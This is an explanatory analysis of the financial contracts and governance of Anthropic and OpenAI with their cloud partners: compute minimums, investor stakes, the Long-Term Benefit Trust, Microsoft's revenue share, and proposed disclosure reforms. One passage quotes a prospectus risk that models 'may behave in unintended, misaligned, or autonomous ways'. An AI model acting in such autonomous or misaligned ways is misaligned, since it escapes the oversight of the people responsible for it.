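Anthropic's larger obligations to its partners are for computing. Cape Fear Advisors, which publishes research on AI companies' finances, wrote in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* in July 2026 that Google and Amazon disclosed their Anthropic contracts in filings only as part of larger totals. Google included its contract in a backlog of hundreds of billions of dollars, and Amazon referred to an "amended commercial arrangement."

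*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum amounts given in an amended version of Anthropic's prospectus, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) takes the end dates from the original.

| Partner | Minimum spending | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | May 2033 |
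| Total | $276.2 billion | |

Anthropic owes these amounts even if it doesn't use the computing capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. It can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches the agreement and fails to fix the problem. It can also cancel parts of the Microsoft contract if Microsoft never delivers the capacity.

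The minimums average about $16.5 billion a year for Google and $11 billion for Amazon. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that pace, the two minimums would take about 40 percent of its annual revenue, twice the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft. But Anthropic's payments buy computing that it would have to buy from someone anyway, while OpenAI pays for computing on top of its revenue share.

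If Anthropic's sales halved, payments under a 20 percent revenue share would also halve, but the minimum payments would stay at $27.5 billion a year and take up about 80 percent of the reduced revenue. A developer with large fixed bills has a strong reason to keep selling, even when it doubts a product's safety.

Other commitments are less firm. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, but after early 2027 either company can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, depending on delivery and prices. Rijo puts total computing commitments at $895.4 billion. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $671.5 billion in signed contracts and marks $441.7 billion of that as non-cancelable. The headline totals therefore include money the company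 may be able to avoid paying.

AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in commitments by OpenAI, including $250 billion that OpenAI promised to spend on Azure as part of the October 2025 restructuring. OpenAI has not disclosed whether or how it could cancel most of the $730.4 billion. The two companies' commitments are similar in size, but outsiders can examine the exit terms of only one.

### What Amazon and Google own

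Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by June 2026, including $8 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, EconoTimes reported. By September, Amazon valued its whole position at $238.7 billion, about 13 times what it had invested, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

Anthropic never capped its investors' returns. If Amazon had invested under the cap that applied to most of Microsoft's money in OpenAI, six times the amount invested, it could have received at most $108 billion, and the other $130.7 billion would have been available for a public purpose. This comparison may overstate what a cap is worth when a company succeeds, because Amazon might have invested less, or nothing, on those terms.

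Even the value of a disclosed stake is open to dispute. Amazon owns all of Anthropic's outstanding convertible notes. On September 30, Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion, or $15.7 billion less. Cape Fear Advisors expected some gap because the lender and the borrower measure from different positions, but found no explanation for its size.

These notes also distort Anthropic's reported losses. As the company became more valuable, so did Amazon's right to its shares, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a cost. Such changes, which used no cash, accounted for $72.4 billion of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026.

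Contracts limit Amazon to owning 12 percent of Anthropic and Google to 14.99 percent, but they do not cap what those shares can earn. Each investor can waive its own limit. Amazon is projected to hold 14.7 percent after the listing, so either it has waived its limit or the contract measures ownership differently.

Google and Amazon have conditionally promised Anthropic more money. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares under a March 2026 agreement and will provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets revenue targets and certain conditions in its computing contracts. Google can delay the money tied to the revenue targets if Anthropic misses them. Amazon's next $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches computing milestones.

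Amazon's loans to Anthropic link its investment to the companies' commercial dealings. Zinner reports that $6.2 billion in interest-free loans had not converted into shares because conversion would have put Amazon over its ownership limit. If Anthropic has to repay the loans, Amazon can choose to subtract the debt from money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. For example, if Amazon owed Anthropic $2 billion for sales of Claude, it could keep that money and reduce the loan by the same amount. Someone who looked only at cash payments between the companies would then misread both the loan and the sales.

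### What Anthropic published and what it blacked out

Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its prospectus, including the financing agreements with Amazon and Google. Rijo found in these exhibits that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for the rent on its chips. The notes carry 9 percent interest, which is added to the debt every quarter, or 13 percent if they are issued while Anthropic is in breach. A $10 billion note at 9 percent would grow to about $15.6 billion in five years.

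Anyone can now look up how fast Anthropic's unpaid debt to Broadcom will grow, but OpenAI never announced the comparable term in its own contracts, the 20 percent annual increase in unpaid caps.

Large parts of the commercial agreements are nevertheless blacked out. Anthropic withheld the prices of its chips, several prices at which investments convert into shares, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, and the amounts of computing that trigger Amazon's funding.

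The revenue targets are the most important of these for safety. Suppose Anthropic holds back a model for six months because of a dangerous flaw. The delay probably won't affect the financing if Anthropic's revenue over the previous year is twice Google's target, but it could hold up billions of dollars if revenue is only 5 percent above the target. The public knows the condition exists but not how hard it would be to meet.

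Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, which suggests they were not very demanding. It also had about $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) and had drawn none of Google's $20 billion by the end of June. An investor could reasonably conclude that the exact targets are not material, though they may become more important if growth slows or Anthropic spends its cash on computing.

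### A trust instead of a cap

OpenAI's 2019 structure limited investors' returns, whereas Anthropic's limits their say in decisions. Anthropic's directors must weigh shareholders' interests against the company's stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial interest in the company, generally elects most of these directors.

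The trust did not have that power from the start. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust's special Class T shares, which were designed to let it elect more directors over time. The prospectus sets out how voting works now that the company is listed.

| Class of shares | Holder | Vote | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
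| F | The seven founders, through one share | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | The public and other investors | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |

The trust fills most of the board, and the founders can outvote everyone else on the remaining seats, so investors who buy Class A shares cannot elect a director without the founders' support. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of the company but have no ordinary vote because their shares are Class N. Those shares generally become Class A and regain their votes when an unrelated buyer acquires them.

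This looks like strong protection from investors, but it leaves the founders with considerable power. Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, with the trust taking over only if enough of them leave. According to Rijo's account of the exhibits, two charities have irrevocably given Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the right to vote their shares. The founders also own shares, so the people best placed to overrule the trust have a financial interest in the company.

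The prospectus warns investors about all this in a separate group of risk factors on governance, and it calls the structure "novel." Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, explains that Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the trust can elect most of the board. Nasdaq lets such companies opt out of some requirements for independent directors. Those requirements exist partly to protect outside shareholders, so investors give up some of their usual protection under a trust that may put the public's interest ahead of theirs.

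The main conflict would arise over a costly safety decision. If a delay reduced Anthropic's value by $10 billion, Amazon would lose about $1.5 billion on its 14.7 percent stake, and the trust would lose nothing. If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by the same amount, OpenAI's Foundation would lose $2.6 billion, based on its 26 percent stake in October 2025. Anthropic's trustees therefore have less of a financial conflict of interest than their counterparts at OpenAI's Foundation when they choose directors who will weigh safety against profit.

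Anthropic's trust also has nothing to give away. Its shares pay no money, so however profitable the company becomes, the profits will go to the ordinary shareholders. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, owns shares worth well over $100 billion and can spend the proceeds on its mission. Anthropic's structure is meant to influence how the company behaves, and it leaves the distribution of profits to other arrangements, such as taxes and donations.

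It is uncertain whether the trust will use its power. The prospectus can establish who has the right to remove a director, but it is much weaker evidence of whether five trustees would do so against the founders' wishes. Anthropic describes the trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

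### OpenAI's confidential prospectus

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC. It expected the news to leak, according to Associated Press' *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). SEC staff review confidential drafts and ask for changes before the public sees anything. A company must then publish the documents at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

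OpenAI was in no hurry to go public, saying that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company," according to Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. By late October, observers expected the offering in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. AIStockWire noted on November 14 that OpenAI still had no public filing.

Anthropic had also filed a confidential draft in June. Its prospectus became public on October 26, and its shares, offered at $83, began trading on November 19, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. The public had less than four weeks to study the contracts before the sale, and critics of OpenAI's terms may have just as little time.

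A public prospectus from OpenAI would probably settle several open questions. The cap on its payments to Microsoft is reportedly $38 billion, more than 4 percent of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March 2026, and Microsoft owns about a quarter of the company. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to argue that investors don't need to know the amount. Investors would also want to know the revenue-share rate, the rules for canceling computing contracts and how many shares the Foundation's warrant could create, because new shares would dilute other shareholders.

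OpenAI would have much less reason to explain its old return caps. Nobody can claim money under them anymore, so a new investor can value the company without knowing who held the unidentified $175 billion of the 2023 total. But that information would help the public judge whether the nonprofit got a fair price for its residual.

### Terms that matter to the mission but not to investors

A contract can be material to one party but not the other. Microsoft's shares held by outside investors were worth $3.6 trillion at the end of 2025, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026). The reported $38 billion limit on OpenAI's payments is about 1 percent of that. A Microsoft shareholder could reasonably ignore the limit, even though it determines how much money OpenAI has left for research, safety and payouts to a charity that holds a stake in it.

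Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic's suppliers tend to name it in their filings when its contract makes up a large share of their revenue. Akamai, an internet services company, names Anthropic, whose contract is worth about $1.7 billion a year, or 39 percent of Akamai's revenue. The Google contract is about ten times as large but equals only about 4 percent of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which refers to the customer as "a private company." Amazon is an exception, naming Anthropic even though the contract is worth 1.5 percent of its revenue.

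The rules on related parties also have a gap. Anthropic's prospectus defines its principal holders and related persons by their voting shares. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, and Cape Fear Advisors observed that Anthropic's largest relationships therefore fall outside the sections meant to reveal conflicts of interest. The prospectus describes the deals elsewhere, but a reader who checked only the section on related parties would miss two companies that supply, finance and partly own Anthropic while also competing with it.

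Investors and the public want some of the same information. A serious accident could destroy a developer's share price, so safety can be material. Anthropic's 18 summary risks include the possibility that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways." A prospectus is more reliable than a blog post because a company that misleads investors about such a risk can face lawsuits.

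The filing is still a document for selling shares. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Investors ask how likely an accident is to reduce the value of their shares. If a disaster would mostly harm people outside the company, the loss to shareholders may be a tiny part of the harm, and disclosure written for shareholders will give the disaster too little weight.

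Some clauses with almost no dollar value could still matter a great deal to the mission. A contract might let a partner see an unreleased model early, require a developer to consult the partner before delaying a launch, or decide who chooses the experts in a dispute about AGI. Such a clause might not change what investors would pay for shares, so a company could lawfully redact it if it was also confidential. Regulation S-K permits these redactions but does not require them, so Anthropic could publish Google's revenue targets if its contract with Google allowed it to.

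## How an outsider can assess the incentives

Outsiders rarely see the complete contract between an AI developer and its partner, but they can still work out much of what a payment rewards by asking a few questions about it and checking how reliable each answer is.

### Seven questions about a payment

1. Who receives the money? The answer should include any company in which the developer's directors or executives own a stake.
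2. What does the size of the payment depend on? A partner that takes a percentage of sales gains from growth even if the developer loses money. One that takes a percentage of profit also wants lower costs. A shareholder wants a higher share price, which can rise years before there is any profit.
3. Who comes first if there isn't enough money for everyone?
4. What is the most the partner can receive? A limit has little effect on a partner that expects to stay far below it.
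5. What event would end or change the payment? It could be a date, a revenue target or the arrival of AGI.
6. Who decides whether that event has happened? Someone who gains money from one answer is a poor judge.
7. What does the partner earn outside this contract?

Microsoft needs three sets of answers, because it owns OpenAI shares, takes a percentage of OpenAI's sales and sells it computing.

### Where the answers are, and how far to trust them

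A signed contract is the best evidence, because it binds both sides. But companies black out some terms and can amend the rest. OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft became public in 2026, after the companies had changed its AGI terms several times.

Securities filings come next. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in them, and auditors check the annual figures. Microsoft (2026) puts its stake in OpenAI at about 25 percent in its annual report for the year to June 2026. The anonymous cap table that circulated earlier in the year showed almost 27 percent, but the filing deserves more trust. Filings give less detail, since a company can often combine several kinds of income in one figure.

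Witnesses testify under oath, but they answer only what the lawyers ask, and their figures may be old. Microsoft executive Michael Wetter put the company's revenue from the OpenAI partnership at about $9.5 billion. Quartz reported this in May 2026 without mentioning that the figure only ran to March 2025. Microsoft earned more than twice as much from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 alone.

Company statements are usually accurate, but companies choose what to leave out. In April 2026, OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP* announced that payments to Microsoft would continue "at the same percentage but subject to a total cap," without disclosing the percentage or the cap.

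Leaks vary the most in reliability. Reuters (2026) attributes the reported $38 billion limit on OpenAI's payments to one unnamed person. OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 are much stronger evidence, because auditors had checked them and the Financial Times independently verified the documents, according to Zitron. Such a leak can be a more useful source of figures than an official announcement.

Outsiders can draw wrong conclusions from an accurate leak. Zitron reported in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* that Microsoft received $493.8 million from its revenue share in 2024. Dividing that by 20 percent gave sales of at least $2.47 billion, about $1.2 billion below the figure in earlier press reports. Similar arithmetic for 2025 led Zitron to doubt that OpenAI could reach its projected $13 billion. The audited accounts later showed sales of $3.7 billion for 2024 and about $13 billion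 for 2025. The reported payments may have been genuine, but they were not 20 percent of OpenAI's total sales.

### OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2026

In the table, "published" means one of the companies has confirmed the answer, and "reported" means the answer comes only from the press or leaked documents.

| Question | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the money? | Microsoft, as shareholder, revenue-share partner and cloud supplier | Published |
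| What does the revenue share depend on? | OpenAI's sales, including those through other cloud companies | Published |
| What is the rate? | 20 percent | Reported |
| Which sales does it exclude? | No reliable answer | Unknown |
| Where does Microsoft rank if OpenAI closes? | Its rights do not match its percentage of the shares, but it has not explained how | Unknown |
| What limits its return on the shares? | Nothing | Published |
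| What limits the revenue share? | A total cap | Published |
| How large is that cap? | $38 billion | Reported |
| Do payments from before April 2026 count toward it? | No reliable answer | Unknown |
| What ends the revenue share? | Reaching the cap or the end of 2030, but not AGI | Published |
| Who settles a dispute about what OpenAI owes? | No reliable answer | Unknown |
| What does Microsoft earn outside the revenue share? | Income from OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and from a license to its technology through 2032 | Published |
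| When must OpenAI buy those services, and can it cancel? | No reliable answer | Unknown |

The companies have published most of the dates and events but few of the amounts, and they have said little about how they calculate what OpenAI owes. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, describes the 20 percent as a share of sales of products such as ChatGPT subscriptions, so some revenue may be excluded.

Exclusions from the shared revenue matter more now that AGI no longer affects the payments. If OpenAI could argue that $5 billion of $100 billion in sales fell outside the agreement, it would owe Microsoft $1 billion less, at a 20 percent share. Partners in such agreements often have a right to inspect the other company's books, but neither company has announced whether Microsoft has that right.

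OpenAI's switch to ordinary shares did not fully settle the order in which investors are paid. Microsoft wrote in its July 2026 filing that its "liquidation rights and priorities differ from" its "underlying ownership interest." Microsoft therefore calculates its gains and losses on OpenAI from what it would receive if OpenAI paid out its net assets, rather than from its percentage of the shares.

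Suppose OpenAI failed and had $20 billion left for shareholders. Microsoft's quarter would be worth $5 billion. If Microsoft had the right to be repaid first, it would recover the full $11.9 billion it has paid in. If newer investors came first, it might get nothing. The filing does not show whether Microsoft would get more or less than its percentage implies. The difference might be small at OpenAI's recent valuations, but it affects how much Microsoft could lose from a risky strategy.

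### Splitting Microsoft's $24.1 billion

Microsoft reports its revenue share and its other income from OpenAI as a single figure, which was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026. An outsider can estimate how much of that was revenue share by applying the reported 20 percent rate to OpenAI's sales over the same twelve months.

No one has published those sales, but they can be added up from press reports. OpenAI's sales were about $13 billion in 2025, including $4.3 billion in the first half, which leaves $8.7 billion for the second half. Sales were $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI第二季度营收67亿美元 增速18%远不及对手Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The total for the four quarters is $21.1 billion, which is used here as the high figure.

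The low figure is $13 billion, OpenAI's sales for calendar 2025. It is too low for total sales because OpenAI grew quickly in 2026, but it is roughly the amount Microsoft's percentage would apply to if the agreement excluded 38 percent of the year's sales.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sales that count | $13.0 billion | $21.1 billion |
| Revenue share at 20% | $2.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
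| Microsoft's cloud and other revenue from OpenAI | $21.5 billion | $19.9 billion |
| Revenue share as part of the $24.1 billion | 10.8% | 17.5% |

Computing and other services therefore provided more than 80 percent of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI, but a smaller proportion of its profit. If Microsoft kept 30 percent of the revenue from those services as profit, the revenue share, which costs almost nothing to collect, would account for 29 to 41 percent of its profit from OpenAI.

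The true revenue share could still be below the low estimate. Microsoft received $454.7 million in the first half of 2025, according to Zitron's documents. That is 10.6 percent of OpenAI's reported sales for the period. The same percentage of $21.1 billion would be $2.2 billion.

A full 20 percent would have been $860 million, about $405 million more than Microsoft received in those six months. The Decoder suggests that the leaked payments are what remained after Microsoft subtracted the revenue share it owed OpenAI. This probably accounts for only part of the gap, because Microsoft paid OpenAI only $303 million in the whole of 2025, according to Quartz. Either the agreement excluded some sales, or the accounts record part of what Microsoft owed somewhere else.

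The estimate could also be wrong because of timing. Since October 2025, OpenAI has had longer to make its payments. If Microsoft counted only half of the high estimate as revenue that year and the rest later, the revenue share would be $2.1 billion and everything else would be $22 billion.

At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion, equal to 91 days of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI that year, although Microsoft generally asks customers to pay within 30 to 60 days. This is weak evidence that revenue-share payments were postponed, because rapid growth could also explain the difference by making the most recent bills much larger than the year's average.

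OpenAI's accounts provide a check that does not depend on the 20 percent rate. Quartz reported that OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion of the $17.2 billion it paid Microsoft in 2025 as research and development. A share of sales is not a research expense, so at most $6.6 billion could have been revenue share, and that amount also had to cover much of the cost of serving customers. If the proportions were similar in the year to June 2026, at least $14.8 billion of Microsoft's $24.1 billion did not come from the revenue share. The exact split is uncertain, but computing was clearly the larger part.

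More recent figures fit this pattern. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported, from Microsoft's quarterly filing, that Microsoft earned $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026. OpenAI's own sales were also $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. A 20 percent revenue share would account for $2 billion of Microsoft's $10 billion, and other payments for the remaining $8 billion. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI equalled OpenAI's total sales, so OpenAI needed more money to pay its staff and its other suppliers.

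OpenAI provided about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue that quarter, up from 7 percent in the year to June. If that share stays above 10 percent for a full year, Microsoft will have to report OpenAI as a large customer too, regardless of its stake in OpenAI.

### What Microsoft would lose from a delay

The payments become incentives only when someone has a decision to make. Suppose OpenAI postpones a model for safety testing and, as a result, loses $5 billion in sales, buys $2 billion less computing from Microsoft, and falls in value by $10 billion.

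| Microsoft's interest | Loss |
|---|---|
| 25 percent of the shares | $2.5 billion |
| Revenue share at 20 percent | $1.0 billion |
| Cloud profit, at 30 percent of sales | $0.6 billion |
| Total | $4.1 billion |

The last two losses may not be permanent. If OpenAI reaches its payment cap later, Microsoft still receives the $1 billion, just late. If OpenAI's sales stay at $10 billion a quarter, it would pay about $37 billion between April 2026 and the end of 2030. Even modest growth would bring that to the reported $38 billion cap, assuming earlier payments don't count toward it. And if OpenAI has to pay for computing whether or not it uses it, Microsoft keeps the cloud income as well.

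Microsoft's whole loss would then come from its shares. Its strongest financial reason to oppose this delay would be its stake in OpenAI, which no longer has a cap on returns. An outsider who looked only at Microsoft's reported revenue from OpenAI, most of which comes from computing, would miss that reason.

### Testing a claim about the mission

Some claims about a company's mission depend on undisclosed terms. An outsider can ask what terms would make such a claim false, and then whether those terms are plausible.

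This test would have worked on OpenAI's 2019 statements. OpenAI wanted most of the value it created to benefit everyone, and the nonprofit was to receive whatever remained above the caps. If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would get less than half only if the caps totaled more than about $250 billion. Raising $25 billion under a cap of 10 times the investment would have been enough to reach that total. OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars and had set no limit on the total. An outsider could therefore have seen in 2019 that the claim depended on a limit OpenAI had not promised, and by 2023 the caps came to $275 billion.

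A current claim is that OpenAI's directors can delay a dangerous model because they may consider only the mission in safety decisions. Three kinds of hidden terms could undermine that claim.

Sam Altman testified that Microsoft could commercialize AGI only to the extent that OpenAI did. He has an interest in that answer, but it was specific and under oath, so a contract term letting Microsoft release a model that OpenAI withheld seems unlikely.

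OpenAI might also have to keep paying for computing during the delay, and a long delay would reduce its sales. Anthropic's published contracts require large minimum payments, so OpenAI's quite likely have similar terms. If OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment were spread evenly over ten years, it would cost $25 billion a year, compared with sales of about $40 billion a year at the latest quarterly pace.

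Finally, investors might be able to withhold money if OpenAI missed a target. Google can do this to Anthropic, and OpenAI's 2024 investors gave it a deadline for restructuring. A similar condition tied to revenue or a product launch is therefore plausible, though nobody has shown that one exists.

Under this test, the directors' legal right to delay a model is well supported, but their practical freedom to use that right is much less certain. OpenAI could settle part of the question without disclosing prices by stating whether any contract penalizes it for a safety delay.

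An outsider can always imagine another hidden clause, so the test needs a limit. A clause deserves serious attention if the company has agreed to a similar one before, or if a comparable company has published one.

The test also misses pressure that isn't written into any contract. Weiss argues that investors who control a startup's money, computing or technical knowledge can influence formally independent directors, because they may give in rather than watch the company fail. Microsoft's 2023 offer to hire OpenAI's staff changed the board's choices in this way, and reading every contract beforehand would not have revealed it.

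### What companies could disclose

The easiest reform would be to publish the end date of each payment, the events that change it, and who decides whether they have happened. OpenAI and Microsoft already publish some of this. The main objection is that a target can reveal a company's forecast. For example, if Anthropic published the revenue it needs to unlock Google's money, competitors would learn how fast it expected to grow. It could publish each target after the deadline, but outsiders would then learn about the pressure to meet it only after it had ended. It would be better to withhold the number and disclose whether a safety delay could make the developer lose its funding.

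Publishing caps by class of investor would have helped most under OpenAI's old structure. For each class, the company would have listed the amount invested, the most it could still receive and its place in the order of payment. Collecting the numbers would have taken little work, because the company needed them to pay people correctly. The larger drawback is that new investors could have demanded whatever earlier ones had received. Large investors could also have objected that publishing figures for a class with one member would expose a private contract. Microsoft would have been such a class, but it held a third of the 2023 total, and hiding its terms would have made the rest much less informative. OpenAI no longer has return caps, so the equivalent disclosure today would be the size of Microsoft's payment cap and the terms of the Foundation's warrant.

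A yearly summary of side dealings would replace the estimate of Microsoft's revenue with a reported figure. It would give separate totals for computing, revenue shares, licenses and business with companies that executives partly own. OpenAI already sorts its payments to Microsoft by type of expense, so much of the work is done. Tracing executives' outside interests would take more effort. Companies might object that competitors could work out their computing costs, but a yearly total would not reveal the price of a chip unless competitors also knew how many chips the total covered.

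Payment totals can still leave out part of a deal. According to Quartz, Satya Nadella testified that Microsoft gave OpenAI discounted computing in its early years and expected promotional benefits in return. A list of payments would have shown a small bill but not those expected benefits, so the summary would need to describe what each side receives as well as what it pays.

If some terms are too sensitive to publish, an independent auditor could read every contract in confidence and publish an opinion. This is the most expensive option, because the auditor would need accountants, lawyers and people who understand model releases. The public would also have to trust a conclusion it cannot check. The reviews of OpenAI's restructuring by the attorneys general had this weakness.

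Such an opinion would be more useful if the auditor answered three narrow questions: whether any partner can penalize a safety delay, whether any payment depends on a technical judgment that the developer makes itself, and what range of values the auditor found for a charity's claim. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays may hesitate to give an unwelcome answer, so it would be better for a state attorney general to appoint the auditor, though the company could still pay.

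### What state AI laws require

None of the three main state laws on frontier AI appears to require these disclosures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they manage serious risks and to report safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

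Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to the auditor proposal. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But it is a safety law and gives auditors no obvious reason to ask whether a nonprofit received a fair price or how much a partner earns.

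If a developer promised in its safety framework that no investor or supplier could penalize it for delaying a dangerous model, an auditor checking that promise would have to read the contracts. A state that required such a promise could learn about the terms most relevant to safety while leaving the prices private. It would still need a separate rule to find out how much money a charity had given up.
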